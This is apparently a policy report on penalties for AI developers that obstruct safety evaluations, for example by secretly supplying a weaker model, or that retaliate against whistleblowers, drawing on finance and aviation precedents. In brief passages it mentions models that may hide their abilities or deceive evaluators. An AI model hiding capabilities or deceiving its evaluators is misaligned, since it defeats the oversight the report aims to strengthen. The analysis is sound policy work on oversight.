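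Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and CARMA, propose letting the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation, and an individual up to $10,000. People who knowingly and wilfully retaliated could also go to prison for up to a year. The maximum would rise to five years if they used or threatened violence, or if their victim had reported a substantial and specific danger to the public. Someone who punished the contact for reporting the swap would usually face the one-year maximum, because the contact reported a violation, not a danger.

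A weakness of the proposed fine is that a company could in principle lose 1% of its revenue over one badly judged transfer, because the contributing-factor test does not require bad intent. The 1% is a maximum, but Congress should reserve the upper range for deliberate retaliation.

Federal criminal law already covers some retaliation. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which Congress added after the Enron scandal, anyone who intentionally harms a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence faces up to ten years in prison. The law covers harm to a person's "lawful employment or livelihood", and the offender need not be the victim's employer. It could therefore protect outside researchers, whom most American whistleblower laws leave out.

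The section seldom applies because a case must meet all of its conditions. The report must concern a federal crime, and breaking SB 53 is not one. The report must also be true, so someone who makes a reasonable mistake is not protected. The recipient must be a federal officer, or someone acting for the federal government, whose work includes investigating or prosecuting crimes. Gitau and colleagues write that a report to Congress or an attorney general would not count. That seems right for Congress and California's attorney general, but the US attorney general supervises federal prosecutions, so a report to that office probably would count. Prosecutors must also prove intent to retaliate beyond a reasonable doubt, and the victim cannot bring the case.

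The section might well cover the contact's dismissal if the developer had sent the weaker model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a false description and she had told the FBI, but it would not cover her report to California.

| Rule and status | Maximum penalty | Punishes obstruction? | Punishes retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | $1 million per violation | Only through a false statement or a broken framework | No |
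| California Labor Code 1102.5, in force | $10,000 per employee for each violation | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | $1 million per violation per day | Yes, if it denies access to an IVO or compliance auditor | No |
| EU AI Act, fines available since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for official evaluations | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, in force | 6% of worldwide turnover | Yes, for audits of very large platforms | No |
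| EU Whistleblower Directive, in force | Set by each member state | Only hindering a report | Yes |
| AIWI and CARMA amendments, proposed | 1% of worldwide revenue; up to 5 years in prison for individuals | No | Yes |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), in force | 10 years in prison, and a fine | No | Only for true reports of federal crimes to federal officers |

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer treats obstruction purely as a business decision. It compares its gain from silence, G, with the expected fine, pF, where F is the fine and p is the probability that it will have to pay. The fine deters it only if pF > G, which means p must be greater than G/F.

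Meta, which took part in METR's spring pilot, reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so a 1% fine would be about $2 billion. Gitau and colleagues say that revenue in the AI industry often exceeds $5 billion a year, and 1% of $5 billion would be $50 million. The table shows the probability above which each fine would deter.

| Gain from silence | $1 million cap | 1% of $5 billion | 1% of Meta's revenue |
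|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 1% | 0.025% |
| $20 million | Cannot deter | 40% | 1% |
| $100 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 5% |

A single $1 million fine cannot deter a developer that stands to gain more than that, even if it is certain to be fined. A large developer could easily gain that much by avoiding a few weeks' delay to a launch.

The real probability is likely to be low, because four things must happen before a developer pays the maximum fine: someone who knows about the swap must report it, and an authority must take up the report, prove the violation, and obtain that fine. If each step has a 50% chance, the probability of all four is about 6%, so the fine would have to exceed 16 times the gain to deter the swap. For a swap worth $20 million, that is more than $320 million.

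For Meta, that is less than 0.2% of revenue. For a developer with revenue of $5 billion, it is 6.4%, more than the Digital Services Act allows. A young company may have had modest revenue last year but have a great deal to gain from its next model, so a percentage of past revenue can be too small to deter the developers most tempted to cheat. Lawmakers could set the maximum at a share of revenue or a multiple of the gain from cheating, whichever is higher, though an authority would struggle to prove the gain because it would have to show what an honest test would have cost the company.

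Daily fines work well against open refusal, because an IVO that is denied access knows it and can report it at once. If a developer secretly supplies the wrong model for testing, the maximum fine depends largely on when the violation ends. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum is $5 million if the violation ends with a five-day test. It is $180 million if the violation continues until the developer supplies the right model and the substitution is discovered after 180 days. The bill does not settle which reading applies, and Congress should choose the second so that longer concealment brings a larger fine.

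Penalties for retaliation also affect this calculation, because a developer that retaliates with impunity makes employees less likely to report later obstruction, which lowers the fine it can expect. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation discouraged over 40% of the whistleblowers in their sample, all of whom reported anyway. It presumably stops others from reporting. If the contact's dismissal made the next employee half as likely to report a swap, p would fall from about 6% to 3%, and the fine needed to deter a $20 million swap would double to $640 million.

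Beri and Baker also propose paying whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the sanction, as American financial regulators do. The contact would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine, much less than the $1.12 million in pay and shares she could lose in two years. She would receive at least $5 million from a $50 million fine. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample had a moral motive and only 27% a financial one, but rewards were rarely available to them. Rewards suit employees better than evaluators, who would gain a financial interest in unfavourable findings.

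These figures are only illustrations. Exposure also brings bad publicity, and managers may fear a scandal more than the fine. But officials rarely impose the maximum, and few would fine a company $2 billion over one dismissal.

### Penalties other than fines

A company's shareholders pay its fines, while the manager who ordered the swap may keep a bonus for launching on time. Personal liability penalizes the manager directly. A $10,000 fine would mean little to a senior manager at an AI company, and the company might reimburse it, which it couldn't do for a prison sentence. Gitau and colleagues expect criminal liability to work mainly as a threat, with few prosecutions.

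The threat of prosecution may deter less if prosecutors rarely bring charges, and a decision shared among lawyers, security staff and executives is hard to attribute to any one of them. The proposal also covers any employee who "knowingly participates", which could include a personnel officer who only processed the dismissal. Concentrating on those who gave the order would be fairer. A regulator can also fine an executive without a criminal trial, as British regulators did with the chief executive of Barclays.

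Public findings take fewer resources than other penalties. An authority could publish its conclusion that the developer's safety result came from a different model, and require the developer to attach that conclusion wherever it cites the result. This would remove part of the developer's gain, since it could no longer use the result to reassure customers. The penalty works less well against a company whose customers have few alternatives, or one that cares more about reaching the market first.

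Governments can also stop buying from a developer. US agencies can already exclude contractors that lack business integrity, usually for up to three years. For a developer with large public contracts, exclusion could cost more than any fine in SB 53. But agencies may be reluctant to give up a model they depend on, and officials could use the power to punish a company over an unrelated dispute. Congress could reduce both problems by limiting the exclusion to new contracts and ending it once the developer has allowed a proper evaluation.

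The most effective penalty for open obstruction would be a bar on releasing the model until the evaluator has finished. This removes the reason to obstruct, because withholding two days of testing would no longer bring the launch forward. It is also proportionate, since the developer can end the bar by delivering what it owes. A daily fine would not remove the reason to obstruct if a new model would earn more than $1 million a day in profit. The developer could refuse access, pay the FRONTIER Act's fine and still make money until a court stepped in.

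American proposals come close to such a bar but don't quite provide it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so obstruction alone would not justify a suspension. Defying a suspension would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully did so or directed others to could go to prison for up to ten years. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would set fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers shutting systems down and reporting incidents, but excludes incidents during structured testing.

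Fathom (2026), which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revision would let officials order such fixes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The same article describes a more radical plan from Representative Pramila Jayapal to have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release. A developer would struggle to swap the model there without deceiving the government.

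A bar on release should also cover most internal use, and it should have a deadline so that a slow or hostile evaluator cannot hold up a model indefinitely. It cannot prevent a swap that nobody discovers, so fines would still be needed.

### The risk that developers refuse evaluation

Most evaluations are still voluntary, so a developer can avoid any penalty for obstructing one by refusing it. Even an honest developer might refuse. Suppose a company with revenue of $5 billion thinks there is a 1% chance that an innocent mix-up over model versions will lead to a fine of 1% of its revenue. Agreeing to the evaluation would then cost it $500,000 in fines on average, while refusing would cost it nothing in fines. The company could also agree only to a test so narrow that little could go wrong, which would be harder for the public to notice than a refusal.

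Nobody has good evidence on how AI developers would react to these penalties. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was talking about inconsistent state rules and their cost to smaller businesses, so his warning is only loosely relevant here. The largest developers also have reasons to keep their evaluators. Amodei and Altman both publicly promised embedded evaluators, and a company that expelled them as soon as obstruction became punishable would look as though it had something to hide.

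If developers did withdraw, a sound response would be to make evaluation compulsory. Refusing an IVO would itself be a violation under the FRONTIER Act, so a very large developer could not escape the fines by keeping evaluators out. But a company facing daily fines might have its lawyers work out the minimum it must provide, whereas OpenAI gave METR's August investigators more than it had first planned. Voluntary evaluations would therefore still be useful alongside compulsory ones.

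Until evaluation is compulsory, lawmakers can limit how many developers withdraw from it by punishing deception but not restricted access. They could fine a developer for knowingly giving an evaluator false information, including about which model it has supplied. A developer can avoid that fine by telling the truth, even if it has supplied a weaker model. Refusing access or offering only four days would carry no fine, but the evaluator would be free to tell the public.

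Heavy penalties for retaliating against employees need not wait until evaluation is mandatory, because a developer cannot escape them by turning evaluators away. But while evaluation is voluntary, a developer can avoid penalties for retaliating against evaluators by never signing an agreement with them. Even the FRONTIER Act would leave part of this problem unsolved, because a developer below the Act's highest thresholds could still refuse an IVO's assessment without paying anything.

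## How auditors and whistleblowers have fared in finance

Finance faced this conflict long before AI did. A company listed on an American stock exchange must publish audited accounts, but it chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that challenges its client may lose the business, just as an AI evaluator may lose its access. Congress has responded by giving auditors a duty to report, banning attempts to pressure them, and setting rules on their independence. Employees who report fraud have been able to sue over retaliation since 2002 and have been eligible for rewards since 2010.

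### The auditor's duty to report

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, governs what an auditor must do on learning that a client may have broken the law. The U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1* sets out the steps:

1. The auditor decides whether someone has probably broken the law and how this would affect the accounts.
2. It tells the company's management as soon as practicable, and makes sure the board's audit committee knows unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
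3. It reports to the full board if the effect on the accounts is material, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure to act would justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report.
4. The board informs the SEC within one business day and gives the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor resigns or sends its own report to the SEC within one more business day. If it resigns, it must still send the report.

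If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, it has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC. If the auditor has no copy of that notice by then, the auditor must give the SEC the report by the end of Wednesday. The earlier steps have no fixed deadlines, so an auditor can spend weeks waiting for managers to act.

The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to report. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against an auditor over the contents of its report to the SEC. That protection is clearer than what the FRONTIER Act would give an IVO, which a developer might still sue for breach of confidentiality. However, Section 10A does not prohibit a company from replacing an auditor that has reported it.

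Auditors seldom reach the last step, reporting to the SEC. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, counted 29 such reports from the start of 1996 to May 2003, about four a year. The SEC had brought cases against eight of the 29 companies and was investigating ten more. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem or gone out of business. The reports are confidential, which makes later figures hard to find.

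The accounting profession explained the low number by saying that boards usually act once their auditor tells them about a problem. This is plausible, since a board has a strong reason to act if it knows the SEC will otherwise hear within days. But some auditors also kept quiet. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, and five of the six it had settled ended in suspensions of one to ten years. DiBianco and Lawrence (2007) described later cases in which the SEC censured firms, barred them from practice or made them give up their fees. Some of these cases suggested that even a disagreement over accounting standards could trigger an auditor's duties. The reports that auditors did make were useful, since at least 18 of the 29 led to a case or a continuing investigation, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how much fraud auditors missed or ignored.

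Since 2002, Section 10A has also included rules meant to make auditors less dependent on the managers they examine. The audit committee, whose members must be independent directors, hires and pays the auditor and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. The auditor may not sell the client consulting services such as designing its financial systems, and the partner in charge of the audit must rotate off after five years. The White House accord leaves open who chooses the evaluators. In finance, an audit firm that had a joint business with a company, like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic, would probably be barred from auditing that company.

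### Lying to auditors and threatening them

Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the company's financial statements materially misleading. The SEC's Rule 13b2-2, which implements the ban, also covers people who should have known that their conduct, if successful, could make the statements materially misleading.

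When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it gave examples of conduct that could break it, including threatening to cancel the audit if the auditor objected to the company's accounting, seeking to have a partner removed from the audit for objecting, and offering the auditor future work.

An AI version of this rule would cover much of what the developer might do in the invented case. Sending a weaker model would mislead the evaluator, and hinting that the agreement might not be renewed would be coercion. Asking the nonprofit to take the researcher off the project would closely match the SEC's example of the partner. The rule would bar a developer from corrupting an evaluation it had accepted, but would not force it to accept one. It would also apply before anyone published a misleading result.

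The rule's record is harder to judge because the SEC's annual totals do not count these cases separately. Most of the cases that become public involve lies, such as forged documents or false statements in the letters that managers sign for their auditors. These lies leave written evidence, but a manager can threaten an auditor in conversation without leaving any. Only the SEC can bring a civil case under section 303, so an auditor that loses a client for resisting a threat cannot sue under it.

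Even lies to auditors can be hard to prosecute. A jury convicted Prabhat Goyal, the former finance chief of the software company Network Associates, of lying to its auditors, among other charges. An appeals court threw out the convictions in 2010. It found too little evidence that he had knowingly misled the auditors, rather than taken a view of the accounting that they later disputed. An AI developer that gave evaluators a different version of a model from the one it promised could similarly say it thought the two were equivalent. A written record of the exact version promised would make that claim much less convincing.

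### When an auditor leaves

A listed American company must announce within four business days that its auditor has resigned or that it has dismissed the auditor. It does so in Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, a public filing for important events. The company must disclose any significant disagreement with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit in the previous two financial years and since. According to GAO, it must also disclose whether the auditor had warned of any of the following:

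- The company lacked the internal controls it needed to produce reliable accounts.
- The auditor could no longer rely on what managers told it.
- The audit needed to be much wider, but had not been expanded.
- New information cast doubt on past or forthcoming accounts, and the auditor was not satisfied that the problem had been resolved.

The company has to show the former auditor its disclosure about the departure and ask the auditor to write to the SEC stating whether it agrees. The letter also becomes public, so a company that gives a misleading account risks being contradicted within a couple of weeks by the party that knows most about the departure.

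The SEC received about 2,800 filings reporting a change of auditor in the 2002 financial year, when Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed and many companies needed a new one. SEC staff reviewed all of the filings and used them to look for cases in which an auditor should have made a Section 10A report but had not. In 2008, however, an advisory committee to the US Treasury found that companies usually gave no reason for changing auditors, and recommended that the SEC require one.

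An auditor's resignation filing occasionally alarms investors. In October 2024 the server maker Super Micro Computer disclosed that its auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned because it could no longer rely on representations by management and the audit committee. The company's shares fell by about a third that day. A special committee of its board reported in December that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management, and the company later filed its overdue accounts without restating earlier ones. The notice alerted investors quickly but did not prove fraud, just as an AI evaluator's letter explaining its departure would not prove that a model was dangerous.

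British law puts more of the burden on the auditor. The auditor of a listed company must give a statement of its reasons whenever it leaves, even if its term has simply ended. If the statement contains anything shareholders or creditors should know, the company has 14 days to send it to them or ask a court to block distribution. The court can do so if the auditor is using the statement to seek needless publicity for something defamatory. No official tally shows how many statements have exposed wrongdoing, and many give a routine reason such as a competitive tender. But because every departing auditor of a listed company must write a statement, doing so does not in itself accuse the company of anything.

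Either version would help the nonprofit if its agreement lapsed six months after it reported the swap. The developer would have to acknowledge the dispute over the model, and the nonprofit could correct the developer's account without suing or asking permission. A regulator could also notice if one developer kept losing its evaluators. The weakness, as with auditors, is that an evaluator hoping for work from other developers may prefer to write that it has nothing to add.

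### Retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was supposed to make it safe for employees to report fraud, and its contributing-factor test favours them. An employee who suffers retaliation first complains to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates and can order the employer to reinstate her. Either side can appeal to an administrative judge.

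The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of claims in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). According to The D&O Diary, employees won 13 of the 361 claims decided at the first stage, or 3.6%. On appeal, they won 6.5%.

Most of the employees who appealed never got to argue about the reason for their dismissal. Moberly, quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), wrote that judges found a legal defect in over 95% of cases, such as the wrong type of whistleblower, company, misconduct or recipient, or a complaint filed after the 90-day deadline. OSHA was more willing to examine employers' motives, but employers won almost 90% of the cases it decided on that question, according to Compliance Week. Moberly concluded that OSHA had misapplied the burden of proof. The figures alone are not enough to establish this, because claims are easy to file and many may have been weak.

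The results did not improve with time. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted 21 decisions for employees and 1,211 dismissals between 2002 and May 2011. By then, Congress had closed the law's gap for private subsidiaries. The table totals OSHA's annual figures for Sarbanes-Oxley claims for the 2018 to 2023 financial years.

| Outcome | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
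| The two sides settled | 156 | 19% |
| OSHA dismissed the claim | 466 | 58% |
| The employee moved the claim to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| The employee withdrew | 83 | 10% |
| Total | 803 | |

The 1% figure makes the law look worse than it is. About a fifth of all employees got either a settlement or a favourable decision, and the settlements probably include many of the best claims, because an employer that expects to lose has good reason to settle. The figures do not show how large the settlements were. Employees can also go to federal court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, as Trevor Murray did in his case against UBS. The low success rate is not unique to Sarbanes-Oxley. Across all the whistleblower laws it enforces, OSHA found for the employee in 23 of 3,649 determinations in 2023.

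These results matter for AI because the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send complaints to the same department. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025 while new cases rose slightly, which increased the load from about 22 new cases per employee to 29. The department has proposed moving 38 of the 114 to a new civil rights office, which would handle Sarbanes-Oxley and the other laws that do not concern workplace safety. AI cases would presumably go there too, and few of its investigators are likely to know basic technical terms such as "model checkpoint".

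Moberly's findings also strengthen the case for defining covered persons and reportable subjects broadly. Under narrow definitions, the contact could have excellent evidence of her director's motives and still lose because the swap was not a reportable subject.

### The SEC's rewards

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act created an SEC programme that pays whistleblowers for information. Someone who voluntarily provides original information can receive 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. Awards come from a fund financed by penalties, so they do not reduce what victims receive.

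According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, some 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275. In the 2026 financial year it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). A whistleblower's chances of an award are clearly small, but dividing awards by tips gives only a rough estimate because most awards relate to tips from earlier years.

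Payments also vary widely. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of the 2026 financial year, yet the year's total was more than double the previous year's. Even a successful whistleblower can go unpaid. In 2025 the SEC recognised one person whose information had substantially advanced an investigation, but it had no money to share because it had not yet collected any from the wrongdoers.

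The larger threat to the programme is that rewards depend on enforcement. National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) shows that the SEC's enforcement actions fell from 784 in 2023 to 348 in 2026. Awards often come years after the cases they are based on, so the decline may not yet have fully affected whistleblowers. Meanwhile, Jarvis's *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (2026) reports that lawyers attributed a surge of tips to AI.

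California could not copy the SEC's formula for whistleblower awards unchanged, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million and SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. If the attorney general won the maximum penalty for a single false statement, the person who reported it would get nothing under that formula.

The programme largely excludes outside auditors. Someone who learns of a client's violation during an audit required by securities law generally cannot claim an award for reporting the client, because auditing firms are already paid to look for such violations and have their own duty under Section 10A. If such awards were allowed, an employee of the firm might gain by skipping the firm's procedures and going directly to the SEC. However, the employee can qualify by reporting that the firm itself failed to investigate or report the violation, and the award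 may then include a share of the sanctions against the client.

Internal auditors and compliance staff face a similar exclusion, but it can lapse 120 days after they tell the audit committee, a senior compliance officer or their supervisor. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to a compliance employee whose company had failed to act within that time.

This is a sensible model for evaluators, who should not profit from unfavourable findings. But if the nonprofit suppressed the researcher's finding to keep its access, a reward for reporting the suppression would make it riskier.

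### Who detects fraud, and whether rewards help

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first brought each one to light. Employees accounted for about 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators for about 13% each, auditors, whose job was to inspect the accounts, for 10%, and the SEC for 7%.

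The study suggests two reasons. Auditors had little to gain from exposing a fraud, and those who exposed one were more likely to lose the client. Employees had better information but often suffered for using it. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act keep part of what the government recovers. The law is especially useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

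The study could count only frauds that came to light. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how many did not. The firm's former clients all had to find new auditors, which had no reason to protect Andersen and a strong reason not to inherit its mistakes. The economists compared how often fraud surfaced at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. If that is roughly right, most fraud goes undetected even in a mature system with compulsory audits, licensed auditors and a powerful regulator. The estimate also suggests that AI developers should periodically have to let in an evaluator that has no existing relationship with them to protect.

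Later research looked at whether whistleblowing and rewards deter misconduct:

- Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the Dodd-Frank programme. Some companies had already been exposed to similar rewards because they had state pension funds as shareholders and those states had their own false claims laws. Compared with these companies, the newly exposed ones became 12 to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud.
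- Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied False Claims Act suits in regions where court rulings had made rewards easier or harder to obtain. Stronger incentives brought more suits, and a larger share of them led to a settlement or persuaded the government to join.
- Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) compared American enforcement cases with and without a whistleblower. Those with one ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

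The comparison by Call and colleagues is the weakest evidence of an effect, because employees may be more likely to report the most serious frauds. Berger and Lee come closest to measuring deterrence, though their result depends on the two groups of companies having followed similar trends before 2010. Together with the health-care figures, these studies make a good case that rewards produce useful reports and prevent some fraud, but they do not show that rewards would work as well for AI safety. An accountant can compare an invoice with a bank statement, while an engineer who suspects that a model hides its abilities may have no evidence that definite to send. The swapped model is closer to the accountant's case, because a connection record can be checked against the promised version.

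### The search for a letter writer at Barclays

In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter, apparently from a shareholder, criticising a senior employee the bank had recently recruited. Some of the allegations concerned the chief executive, Jes Staley, who had known the employee for years. After a second anonymous letter arrived, Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written them, but colleagues told him this would be inappropriate. He tried again the following month, mistakenly believing he now had clearance. The security team obtained help from an American law enforcement agency but did not identify the author.

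In May 2018 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Staley a total of £642,430. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, because he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the matter. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million that December. Staley kept his job until 2021, when he left over an unrelated matter.

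The search for the letter writer was enough, and nobody had to show that the writer was an employee, that the allegations were true or that anyone had suffered retaliation. That makes the case especially relevant to evaluators, whose small teams are easy to search.

The penalty still looks modest for a man who earned millions a year, and critics thought the regulators should have removed him. They could fine him personally because British law holds senior bankers to individual conduct rules. AI executives have no comparable regulator. But even without a licensing system for executives, a legislature could forbid attempts to identify someone who has reported to an authority. Developers would need an exception for investigating real leaks, and only people with no stake in the report should be allowed to investigate. Under that rule, neither the director in the invented case nor anyone he supervised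 could search for the contact.

### What would carry over to AI

An audit firm's resignation puts some pressure on a listed company because the company must have an auditor. It has to explain the change and find another firm willing to sign. If an AI evaluator resigns in protest, a developer with no legal duty to have an evaluation can launch the model anyway. Section 10A's threat of resignation would therefore have little force in AI until evaluation became compulsory, as it would for the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act. Section 10A's other idea, a short deadline after which the evaluator must go to the regulator, could work sooner if the law required some authority to receive the report.

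Suspension works as a penalty for auditors who keep quiet only because they need permission to practise. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to register and inspect audit firms. They also want standard terms of engagement to stop developers shopping for lenient auditors. Licensing evaluators this early risks setting requirements that suit a large consulting firm better than a small nonprofit with the best technical staff.

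The lack of settled standards is the hardest gap to fill by legislation. An auditor can point to the accounting rule a client has broken, and another auditor can check. Evaluators still disagree about what makes a good test of deception, and Brundage and colleagues call the standards for developers' dealings with evaluators "nascent". If an evaluator leaves after a dispute over its methods, readers may not know whom to believe. Standards matter much less when the dispute is about the facts of access, such as which model the developer supplied.

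| Device from finance | Could it work while evaluation is voluntary? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report to the board, then the regulator | Partly | An authority that must receive the report |
| Suspension of evaluators who keep quiet | No | Licences, and standards for judging their work |
| Ban on misleading or coercing evaluators | Yes | A statute, and a record of what the developer promised |
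| Public notice and letter when an evaluator leaves | Yes | A contract or statute that counts non-renewal as leaving |
| Rewards for employees | Yes | Fines well above SB 53's cap |
| Ban on searching for the reporter | Yes | An authority that can penalise managers |

The notice given when an evaluator leaves would be the easiest measure to adopt, because developers and evaluators could write it into their access agreements without waiting for Congress. A large cut in access should also trigger the notice, since a developer could otherwise avoid it by keeping an unwelcome evaluator under contract and giving it nothing to test.

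## How inspectors and whistleblowers have fared in aviation and nuclear power

Many of the people who certify American airliners work for the manufacturer, whereas auditors work for a separate firm. Congress has passed a law specifically to stop manufacturers from interfering with these employees. That law is the closest precedent for a ban on interfering with AI evaluators. Aviation and nuclear power also have regulators that send inspectors into the factory or plant and can stop a company from delivering an aircraft or running a reactor, so the two industries are a good test of what such a regulator adds to an employee's right to sue.

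### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has too few staff to check every drawing, test and finished aircraft, so it lets some companies do part of this work themselves under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*, companies routinely do more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft this way. At Boeing, about 1,000 employees known as unit members approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In this role they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still pays them and decides whether to promote them.

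The case for delegation resembles the case for embedded evaluators, because people inside the company know the product best. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, exposed the danger of delegation. Members of Boeing's delegation unit told surveyors that they had often felt pressured to approve tests or ignore possible problems, and that they saw no clear way to reach a sympathetic person at the FAA.

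In August 2020 the FAA alleged that Boeing managers outside the unit had put undue pressure on its members in 2018 and 2019, and again during the inspection of a 787-9 in February 2020. Boeing settled both cases in February 2021 for $1,217,854. The FAA had also accused Boeing of retaliating against a manager in the unit for reporting undue pressure, but it dropped that allegation after reconsidering whether the evidence was adequate, according to the FAA's *Settlement Agreement*. This removed the $33,333 it had sought for the retaliation, less than 3% of the total penalty. Even a regulator with access to the company's records apparently found retaliation harder to establish than interference.

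### The 2020 ban on interference

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. One section (reprinted by FindLaw) makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. The law defines interference as either "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think were intended to improperly influence the member, or giving the member other duties that conflict with her FAA work, whatever the intention.

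The first definition would be a poor model for AI because it could miss subtle or hidden interference. A developer that hints to an evaluator that next year's contract is at risk has not harassed anyone, and secretly supplying a weaker model for testing is egregious but not blatant. An older FAA regulation is broader. It requires the company to ensure that no "other interference" affects unit members' work, so the company can be liable for pressure too subtle to make any one supervisor liable. Individual supervisors also face only small fines, since the penalty provision that the law refers to sets a base maximum of $1,100 for an individual, before adjustment for inflation.

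A unit member must report interference to an office inside Boeing, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA. This leaves the first investigation to the accused company, a weakness that the FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) was meant to offset. Under this notice, which ran until September 2025, Boeing had to tell the FAA about each report within two business days and could not stop unit members from contacting the FAA directly. The notice counted reprisals as interference, including changes to someone's pay, duties or work location, and required an annual anonymous survey of all unit members. The FAA had already given every unit member at Boeing a named contact on its own staff, and an AI regulator could do the same at little expense.

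An allegation of interference was supposed to take about four months to resolve. Boeing had 30 days to investigate and 15 more to report its findings. The FAA then had 75 days to review them, and a separate team had to check any finding that no interference had occurred. But until Boeing revised its procedures in June 2023, it took almost six months on average just to notify the FAA of an allegation. After that, it notified the FAA within a week but often left out details the FAA needed. By 2024 the FAA had closed only 14 of the 34 allegations Boeing had passed on, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

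An inspector who waits a year for an answer still has aircraft to inspect, perhaps under the same manager, but an AI evaluator's access would probably have ended by then.

### Whether the ban changed behaviour

Surveys of the unit members suggest that interference and worry about retaliation have both declined. The share who said they had encountered or perceived interference fell from 40.1% in 2019 to 13.9% in May 2022, according to Aviation Week. The share worried about retaliation for reporting it fell from 37.1% to 24.1%. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) puts perceived interference at 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. It describes a statistically significant improvement between 2022 and 2025 but gives no percentage for 2025.

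The decline between 2019 and 2022 is hard to interpret. Boeing conducted the first survey itself, while an outside firm conducted the second with questions it had developed with the FAA. In an FAA survey conducted between the two, 35% of the Boeing employees questioned raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. The FAA issued its first detailed procedures on interference in September 2022, after the decline, so they cannot explain it. The law might, but so might the crashes, the long grounding of the 737 MAX or Boeing's decision to move unit members under new supervisors.

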